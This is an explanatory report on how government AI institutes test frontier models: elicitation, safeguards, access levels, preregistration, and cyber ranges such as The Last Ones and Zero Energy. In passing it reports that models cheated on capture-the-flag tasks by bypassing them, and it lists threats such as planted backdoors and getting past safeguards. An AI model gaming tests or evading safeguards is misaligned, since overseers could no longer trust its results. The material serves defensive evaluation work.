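# How governments test frontier AI models: third-party evaluation, risk mitigation and evidence for policy

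## What government testing of AI models is and who does it

Governments test frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems, to learn what they can do and how they might cause harm without having to take the word of the companies that develop them. Britain set up the first state institute for this testing in November 2023. Other governments followed, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of these institutes. The institutes focus on a few severe dangers, chiefly AI help with cyberattacks, AI help with chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. They report their findings to the model's developer, which can then fix weaknesses, and to officials who decide whether the state should act.

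A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Because it is general-purpose, the same model that drafts letters and corrects homework may also help somebody break into a computer network.

### Measuring a trained model

A large AI model's abilities can't be worked out from its design in the way that a bridge's strength can be worked out from its drawings. The developer chooses a design, a large amount of text and other data, and an amount of computing power. An automatic process then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is good. Any ability to find flaws in software, for example, comes from this training rather than from a programmer's instructions, and people discover it by giving the model flawed software and checking its response.

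Researchers can roughly forecast a model's general performance from the computing power used to train it, using regularities known as scaling laws. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, describes using these laws to identify models likely to match or beat the best then available, but acknowledges that the method could miss other risky systems. Particular abilities cannot be predicted from a forecast of general performance. AISI found that scores could vary greatly even between areas of cyber work, so a weak result in one area is little guide to results in the others.

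An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. The cheapest kind is automated. Software asks the model hundreds of questions, and a second model often grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model to look for problems. In an uplift study, some volunteers attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with existing tools such as web search, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Ilott and Leung, writing in *Our First Year* in November 2024 as AISI's director and chief technology officer, said that none of these methods was "the" test and that the institute had to combine them.

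A model's results also depend on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, which means getting the model to do as much as it can, or at least as much as the question requires. A tester may reword the instructions, change settings such as the randomness of the output, or give the model some extra training on similar tasks (fine-tuning). The largest step is often to build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, such as a web browser or access to files, feeds the results back to it, and lets it try again. With a scaffold, a model can work through a long task by itself instead of just producing an answer, and people then call it an agent. AISI said in 2024 that its own elicitation was still far from what a determined and well-motivated user might achieve.

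Developers add safeguards, which are technical measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a separate filter over its inputs and outputs. Testing with the safeguards on measures whether they hold, while testing with them off measures the underlying ability that a user would reach by getting past them. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, and AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse.

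All of this assumes that the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and alter them, including by training away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An institute can also test such a model without anyone's permission. The US government's testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessed GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released its weights in June 2026. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, an ability that safeguards restrict in a closed model today will be available without them in an open-weight model in well under a year.

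### Who tests, and what a government adds

Developers test their own models first, and they have the best access and the deepest knowledge of how the model works. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes current procedures for finding out whether a model could make weapons development or advanced cyberattacks easier. Many developers have also published policies on how they will respond to the results. METR, a non-profit evaluator, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Those METR had studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that should trigger a stated precaution. The weakness of self-testing is that a company with a product to sell chooses which risks to look for and judges its own results.

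Third-party testing is evaluation by someone other than the developer or its customers. Private firms and non-profits do some of it, and government institutes do the rest. The private and non-profit evaluators include METR and the British firms Apollo Research and Faculty. They have no product that depends on the result, but they are often short of money.

AISI gave four reasons in October 2024 for having outsiders test at all:

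- Outsiders can check what developers claim about their models' abilities and safety, and can choose for themselves which risks to examine.
- They can make the models safer, for instance by reporting an attack that gets past a safeguard so that the developer can block it.
- They advance the science of evaluation, because more groups are then attacking the same hard problems from different directions.
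- They prepare governments, which can follow abilities and safeguards from one model to the next and adjust policy as they change.

A good non-profit could do everything on that list, including the last item, as long as officials read its reports. The case for a government tester rests on a further benefit, national security, which AISI listed separately.

A test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon is only as good as the tester's account of what stops people from building one now. AISI calls producing such accounts risk modelling, and said that it often needs highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might take them. Intelligence and defence agencies have that information, but developers mostly do not. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* makes the same point in explaining why the institutes matter. For example, a company can test whether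 its model knows a certain fact about a pathogen, but an official with access to classified reporting may know that real groups failed at a step where that fact would not have helped.

Test results can also reach the people who would have to respond. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), described exercises and briefings in which AISI helped national security partners and other departments plan for upcoming AI capabilities.

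Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI cannot publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. The knowledge that makes a government's test better than a company's therefore also makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

### The institutes and their network

The UK launched its institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. It evaluated 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025.

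On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, as GovInsider reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The institute's focus changed less than this statement suggests. It has since published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI systems persuade people, and whether they disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

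The American body, which has had three names, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It and the UK institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024.

In June 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. Testing remained central to the institute's remit, which included voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of AI capabilities that bear on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The new remit also added assessments of foreign models, including searches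 for hidden backdoors.

The centre's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using it by 12 October 2026. Here "super intelligence" means AI in general, not only machines cleverer than any human. President Trump prefers the term, and *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on a cable that extended it to the department's emails, speeches and job titles. The remit on the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre leads unclassified evaluations, and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the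 intelligence agencies on methods and further tests.

The international network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network used an early joint exercise on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, more to try out methods than to find out new things about the model.

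At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute, the American one and the network had all dropped "safety" from their names within ten months. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as other countries with their own institutes, and warns that developers could face a patchwork of competing tests.

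### Why a test is not a certificate

Evaluation, audit, certification and approval are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evaluation measures a model, while an audit checks whether an organisation does what it has promised or what the rules require. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists model evaluations as one of many things an auditor might want to see, along with company records, logs, monitoring systems and code. Certification is an independent body's assurance that something meets a stated standard. Regulatory approval is a legal decision that a product may go on sale, and most institutes cannot grant it.

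*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article on ABC News, described how the US road safety agency runs cars with dummies in them into walls, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. Evaluations of frontier models are similar to these crash tests, but there is no settled equivalent of the national standards used to judge the results.

AISI said early on, in October 2024, that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. Ilott and Leung wrote a few weeks later that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI never endorsed the safety of any model.

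Certifying a model is difficult, and only partly because testing is new. Someone must first decide what level of ability is too much, and AISI wrote that governments and developers still needed a shared framework of thresholds. When testers fail to elicit a dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or someone with more patience and a better scaffold (the software built around a model) may find it later. A model's abilities can also change after testing, because its developer can connect it to new tools and outsiders can invent new ways of using it.

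Two years on, the institutes have far more experience, but nothing in their 2026 publications suggests that they think certification is within reach. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guide to best practice, came out in July. It gives useful detail on how to run automatic tests, the simplest kind, and mostly covers tests that already exist. It leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, uplift studies, tests of what a model tends to do and most of what is peculiar to testing agents. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so the network's ten members have yet to set out together what a score means, which a certificate would depend on.

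In October 2026 the AI Security Institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. The institute was not seeking to mandate requirements, but hoped to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", which certification needs before it can begin. The developer OpenAI was no more confident, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026 that arguments for the safety of AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings "emergent complexity".

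Organisations that buy AI services still need to make their own checks, even when a government has tested the model, according to Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders*.

Certification might come sooner for the firms that test AI models than for the models themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, proposed that AISI help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. This looks feasible, since it is much easier to establish that a laboratory is competent than that a frontier model is safe. But buyers would need to understand that the certification applies only to the testing firm, and that a model the firm tested could still have done badly.

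## Choosing what to test and getting access to the model

Before an institute tests anything, it has to choose a model, identify the harm it is worried about, decide what result would count as worrying, and get enough access from the developer to produce that result. Much of what AISI has published about these preparations dates from October 2024, when it had been testing for less than a year. The international network's guide of July 2026 confirms some of it but does not cover how much access a tester needs or how long a test should take.

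### Choosing the model and the moment

The French institute, INESIA, advises testers who are short of time or money to start from the decision their work will inform. It wants them to ask who will make that decision and which results would change the next step, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A test can wait if no possible result would change what anybody does.

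AISI has never had the staff to test every model. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful abilities, based on their training compute and expected accessibility. Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, but the developer knows the planned figure before training ends, so an institute can use it to plan ahead. Accessibility matters because a model that anyone can download will reach more people, including malicious ones, than a model behind access controls. A fairly strong open-weight model may therefore be worth testing before a slightly stronger closed one. AISI called both measures stand-ins and hoped to replace them with something more rigorous.

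Compute also misses some increases in risk, because a model can become more dangerous without further training. The AI Security Institute listed three kinds of event that should prompt a new test. The first is a model beating the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release. The second is a large change to a model already on sale, such as a connection to web search, a longer context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or a new service that lets customers fine-tune it. The third is a discovery by outsiders, such as a better scaffold or a new way around safeguards.

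An institute can ask developers to announce the first two kinds of event, but nobody will announce the third, and a better scaffold may raise the abilities of every model on the market in the same week. AISI described testing at all these moments as a goal. At the time, it mostly tested models before release, and then again afterwards to get a baseline for judging later models.

### From a risk to a pass mark

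The next step is to build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's ability could lead to real harm. AISI argued that testers cannot turn a score into a judgement about risk without one.

AISI built an early and fairly crude risk model in 2023 with the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm's experts divided a cyberattack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out of a network. They then scored language models on each task against expert performance. They concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But AISI acknowledged that nobody had measured how people did without a model, so the study relied on expert judgement to estimate how much difference the model made.

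The risk model leads to a capability threshold, the level of ability that should trigger a precaution. The ability must be testable. It might remove a barrier that now stops malicious people, or open up a new way of causing harm. AISI's long-term aim was to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it.

The following example uses AISI's reasoning, but its details and figures are invented. Suppose an institute is worried about a novice attempting a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help.

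The institute first describes the novice it has in mind, who has school science, written instructions and nobody to ask. Specialists tell the institute that such people mostly fail because they don't notice when a step has gone wrong, or they notice and can't work out why. Troubleshooting is therefore the ability that matters, and a test of factual knowledge would miss it. AISI's own early studies make this plausible. They found that web search and language models often gave people much the same information, but that models could sometimes help a user work through a problem in a way that search could not. The models were also wrong often enough that they might have set some novices back.

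The threshold might then be: "the model can get a novice past practical failures about as well as an experienced colleague could."

The institute can't test this on the dangerous procedure itself, so it needs a proxy, a harmless task that requires the same skills. It might choose a routine procedure with baker's yeast that tends to go wrong in similar ways. AISI stressed that testers must check the similarity with specialists and not assume it. One way to check is to have people try the yeast procedure without a model. Experienced laboratory workers should succeed, and novices with web search should mostly fail, at about the steps where the risk model predicts failure. If the novices succeed easily, the proxy is too easy to show whether a model helps.

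Next the institute writes 100 short problems, each describing a yeast experiment that has gone wrong. The problems need to be worded the way a novice would word them. For example, a novice would leave out the room temperature, which an expert would mention without being asked, so the model would have to think of asking for it. AISI suggested taking the wording directly from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems.

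The institute also needs human scores for comparison. For example, novices with web search might solve 20 of the 100 problems, and experienced laboratory workers might solve 70. These baselines depend on choices that AISI listed: the volunteers' internet access, time limit, knowledge and motivation. Unmotivated volunteers would lower the baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

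The institute can now set its marks before it sees the model. A score of 70, often called the pass mark, counts as crossing the threshold, so passing is the worrying result. A score of 50 is an early warning that leads to closer testing. AISI wanted its tests to show how near a model was to a threshold, for instance by giving part marks for incomplete answers. The institute would then have time to prepare if the score rose from 35 to 55 between one model and the next.

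The baselines don't settle where the mark should be. A model that scores 60 would still help a novice far more than web search does, and an institute more worried about missing a danger than raising a false alarm might reasonably set its mark there. The written problems also don't test laboratory work, where a novice may misunderstand good advice or carry it out badly. For similar reasons, AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

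In 2026, NAAIMES recommended the same order of work as in this example. It advised testers to decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they are measuring and leaving out, and only then choose the questions. It also recommended human baselines, so that a reader can tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad.

### Three tiers of testing

Evaluators can learn more from an uplift study with volunteers than from 100 written problems, but the study takes far longer, and developers rarely allow much time before a release. In 2024, AISI therefore tested models in tiers, moving a model up a tier only if the results warranted it.

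Tier 1 tests are automated and can cover many subjects at once. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. AISI rated their accuracy as low and had little confidence that they showed the most a model could do. A model moves to Tier 2 if it appears more capable than the previous best model in an area of concern.

In Tier 2, people tailor the elicitation to the model, invent new attacks, read through individual successes and failures, and bring in some expert red-teamers. This takes one to two weeks. A large jump in ability or a worrying finding moves the model to Tier 3. That tier consists of full expert red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, and takes several weeks.

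Tier 1 is the weak point. If its automated tests miss an ability, the institute never runs the more thorough methods that might have found it. AISI said it did not know how far results from one tier could stand in for results from a higher one. An institute can reduce this risk by setting the Tier 1 bar low, as with the mark of 50 above, but its experts then spend time on models that turn out to be harmless. It could also send a few apparently unremarkable models to Tier 3 to find out how often Tier 1 is wrong. That would take a lot of resources, but it is hard to see how else anyone would learn the error rate.

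AISI called the tiers a work in progress and its "ideal end state", and the 2026 guide leaves them out. The closest recent parallel is INESIA's advice to start with light tests and go deeper if they show any sign of something to investigate. The principle is therefore still current, but the exact durations are best read as AISI's estimates from 2024.

### Approving the test before the model arrives

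AISI also saves time by writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft of the report before its staff start setting up the model. Researchers in many fields use this practice, called preregistration.

The preregistered document contains the risk model, background reading, tasks, baselines, scoring method, planned analysis and the general form of the headline claims. Directors and outside advisers can then criticise the test while there is still time to change it. Preregistration also makes it harder to move a pass mark after seeing an unwelcome score.

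Preregistration can't settle every detail of a test. Testers only discover which instructions and tools suit a model by trying them, so AISI preregisters guidelines for elicitation and leaves the final prompts and settings open. A tester who keeps adjusting the prompts until the score looks right can produce almost any result, so in 2024 AISI used one set of tasks for adjusting and a separate set for the final score.

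In 2026, NAAIMES defined preregistration in nearly the same words as AISI and called it best practice. It went further on the separate tasks, recommending two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for adjusting the setup, and 20–30% for the final score. It also told testers to record each change and the reason for it, and to state whether the safeguards were on or off. Anyone following AISI's 2024 procedure today should add these steps.

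### What the tester needs from the developer

A closed model stays on the developer's computers, so testers depend on the developer's consent and sometimes on politics. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that the White House had dropped this restriction by mid-October.

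Even with the developer's consent, a tester who gets only the version that the public will use has to work within its refusals and query limits, and may not be able to ask enough questions for a statistically reliable result. AISI therefore asks for a helpful-only version alongside the ordinary one. Without it, a low score may only mean that the testers were bad at breaking the safeguards.

AISI also asks to switch the safeguards on and off. If testers can't do this one layer at a time, they can't tell from a blocked request whether the model's training or a filter stopped it. The developer may then believe it has several working defences when it has only one.

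Testers also request access to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting can't, so testers without this access may underestimate the upper limit of a model's ability. This matters most when the developer sells fine-tuning to customers, because customers can then do something the testers never tried.

Testers can check their results against the developer's own. If a developer reports 75% on a public benchmark and the institute gets 40%, the most likely explanation is a fault in the institute's setup or a degraded copy of the model, which nobody would have noticed without the developer's figure. NAAIMES recommends making this comparison during early trial runs, but developers do not always share their figures. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI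 assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but the tester cannot verify it.

The developer's staff can tell testers what the documents leave out. Staff who have tested a model for months know which instructions work well with it and which tools it has trouble using. AISI asks for regular technical discussions with them before and during a test. Without this help, testers spend part of a short test rediscovering what the staff already know.

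Time may be the scarcest resource. Charnock and colleagues found that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a failed run, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. Outside evaluators, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI was among those who tested Sonnet 4.5. A week is barely enough for Tier 1, and all three tiers would take more than a month.

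### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to part of this list. They agree to give independent evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but does not define appropriate access in practical terms. It refers instead to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

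In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels (AL) to match those phrases, using the engineering terms black-box, grey-box and white-box. A black-box tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, a grey-box tester can see some of its workings or adjust them to some extent, and a white-box tester sees everything.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
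|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box ("best practice") | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters that the tester can switch off | Outline of training data and internal tests; more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box ("state of the art") | AL1 plus fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus the methods behind the developer's own results | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
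| AL3, white-box ("more innovative") | AL2 plus the model's internal calculations and fuller control of fine-tuning | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The written reasoning listed in the table, or chain of thought, is the text that many models produce on the way to an answer. It can help a tester distinguish a model that couldn't do a task from one that declined to do it. Word probabilities, also listed there, show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. If a model would give a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time, a tester might ask 50 times and never see it, but the probabilities would show the 2% directly. Deeper access can therefore partly make up for a short test, though testers still need time to use what they are given.

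AISI's requests from 2024 roughly match AL2, since they include fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers and point out that companies have already provided most of its parts at various times. The researchers found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

They relied on their own interpretation to match the levels to the Code, and on public reports to describe current practice. Comparing the length of access takes little interpretation, however. A week is a quarter of the Code's 20 business days, and they knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

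### Security threats and the developers' objections

Developers have serious reasons for holding back. The most thorough account of them comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from the developers, and Google supported the project. The report identifies seven threats:

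- Someone steals the model, either by copying its weights or by "distillation", which means training an imitation on a large number of its answers.
- Someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one.
- Someone alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden backdoor.
- Someone finds a way past its safeguards and uses it or passes it on.
- Someone exposes sensitive material by accident.
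- An attacker steals a tester's password or other credentials.
- A tester's access stays open after the test, and an attacker makes use of it.

Few of the report's examples involve testers, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The closest real case is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The report also does not cover government regulators. But attackers can use a stolen password just as effectively against a government laboratory, and an institute that tests models from several rival companies is an attractive target.

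Hurel and colleagues rated the risk of each kind of access against each threat. Even just querying the model carries some risk, because it makes distillation possible. They gave the highest overall rating to "write" access, meaning any ability to change the model's internals, in which they include fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, think AL2, which also includes fine-tuning, is unlikely to create significant security risks.

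The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Fine-tuning is very dangerous if the altered model can reach customers, but much less so if the tester works on an isolated copy that the developer keeps on its own servers and deletes afterwards. Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend isolating the copy. Somebody could still steal it, and it may be more harmful than the original, but the developer can guard it as it guards its other models.

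Trade secrets are a harder problem. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies that other industries already use: confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the developer's premises for the most sensitive documents. AISI divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named people who may see particular material. It uses one code name for each main company and another for each pre-release test, so that a misdirected message reveals less.

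Developers also object that all this takes up their staff's time. A single liaison officer for each test would help, as would standard terms, so that both sides don't have to negotiate each time.

Secrecy matters to the tester too. If a developer keeps the institute's questions, it could train the next model to do well on them, and questions based on classified material might reveal what the government knows. AISI therefore wants no-logging guarantees, which are promises that the developer will not record what the testers ask. Hurel and colleagues, however, recommend logging and reviewing test sessions to catch anyone trying to copy the model. As a compromise, the developer could record only the number and timing of the questions, which would expose most attempts to copy the model by distillation, while the institute keeps the full text on its own secure systems. The developer would have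 to trust the institute to hand over the text if something looked wrong.

A developer that waits 20 business days for a test before releasing a model may fall a month behind a competitor. Developers also often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the testers may examine a version that nobody will use. AISI proposed doing most of the testing on a proxy model, an earlier version close enough to the final one. It had not worked out how to define "close enough", and a late round of training could add an ability that the earlier version lacked. AISI could at least repeat the Tier 1 tests on the final version, which takes a few days, and ask for more time if the scores have changed.

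## Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It uses narrow tasks, which each test one skill on a small target, and cyber ranges, which are practice networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack step by step. In April 2026 AISI reported that a model had completed one of its ranges for the first time. By December two models had completed a much harder range in every run that finished.

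### Narrow tasks with a hidden flag

AISI's narrow tasks take the form of capture-the-flag puzzles, which students of computer security have long used for practice. The tester sets up a system with a weakness and hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside it. The model receives tools and a goal, and has to find the weakness and use it to reach the flag. Software then checks the model's answer against the flag. Because the flag is practically impossible to guess, a correct answer is strong evidence that the model broke in, and nobody has to judge its explanation. The evidence fails if the model got the flag by bypassing the task, and AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations.

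AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a human would need to solve them. In July 2026 its suite had 96 tasks, in areas such as finding software flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). For comparisons with older models it used 70 of them, divided as follows in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*:

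| Level | Human experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, but little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In recent tests, a model got five attempts at each task, and its score for a level was the average success rate. A score of 50% can mean that the model always solves half the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. The second kind of model is more useful to an attacker who can try again, so the results for individual tasks are worth asking for.

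Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023, and that the best averaged 50% by late 2025. No model solved an expert task until 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

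OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview. In AISI's comparison, according to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 had an expert score of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Mythos Preview's score had changed by more than four points since AISI's previous report, which is more than the gap between the two models, so these scores don't justify ranking one above the other.

Narrow tasks are easy to run in large numbers, but they test skills in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, described how the institute started with adapted public puzzles and moved on to its own ranges. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and they barely represented the monitoring that a real intruder must evade.

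### Why a long attack is harder than its parts

On a range, the model starts with a connection to a simulated network, as if an attacker had already gained access. It then has to explore the network, take control of one machine, and use what it finds there to reach others until it achieves a final goal. Most steps depend on earlier ones.

If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can never recover from a failure, it will complete a chain of 32 steps in only about 19% of its runs (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it will complete the chain in about 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only an illustration. But they help explain why a model can do well on narrow tasks and still hardly ever finish a range, and why a small gain in reliability can make a range that looked too hard almost easy.

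AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Taking over the network involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers record how many steps a model completes as well as how often it completes all 32, so they can see progress before a model takes over the whole network.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then completed the range in 2 of 10 runs. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

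In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI found that it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment. Interpreting a failed range result therefore requires knowing where the runs stopped.

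### Zero Energy

By the summer of 2026, The Last Ones was becoming too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had been building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence.

The hardest of these is Zero Energy. The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses that led to the goal, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. The network also went through a security design review and threat modelling, in which designers work out how someone might attack a system, according to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). To succeed, a model has to find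 a mistake the designers didn't know they had made. This makes success more impressive but failure harder to interpret, because if every model had failed, the reason might have been that the network was secure.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

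The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't apply to the public versions. Thesis9 also noted a setup error that gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The twelve runs are not independent evidence because they all used the same network. If the error, or a single flaw the designers overlooked, made the attack possible, it did so in every run. Testing on a second network of similar difficulty would be a better check than another dozen runs on this one.

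The change from no successes to 12 out of 12 may also exaggerate how much the models improved. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the private evaluator Irregular reports results on shorter challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. The real differences could be larger, since scores can't exceed 100%. But because finishing a range requires a long chain of successful steps, even a modest gain on short challenges might take a model from never finishing to always finishing.

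Zero Energy can no longer show which of the two Astra models is better, or how much further their abilities go. AISI intends to test other companies' models, and the range may still be informative for those. Before those results were available, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus" for all of them.

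### How fast the ability is growing

Results from different ranges don't form a single scale, so AISI tracks progress with the time horizon, a method it took from METR. Experts estimate how long a skilled human would need for each narrow task. Testers then run a model on all the tasks and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

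The longest horizon in AISI's cyber tests rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling about every eight months, and called that figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the doubling had sped up over time and that recent models had exceeded even its previous trends.

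In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours at the older rate of doubling every eight months, and to about 34 hours at the revised rate of every 4.7 months. An official planning with the older rate would expect models to manage a 40-hour task about a year and a half later than the revised rate implies.

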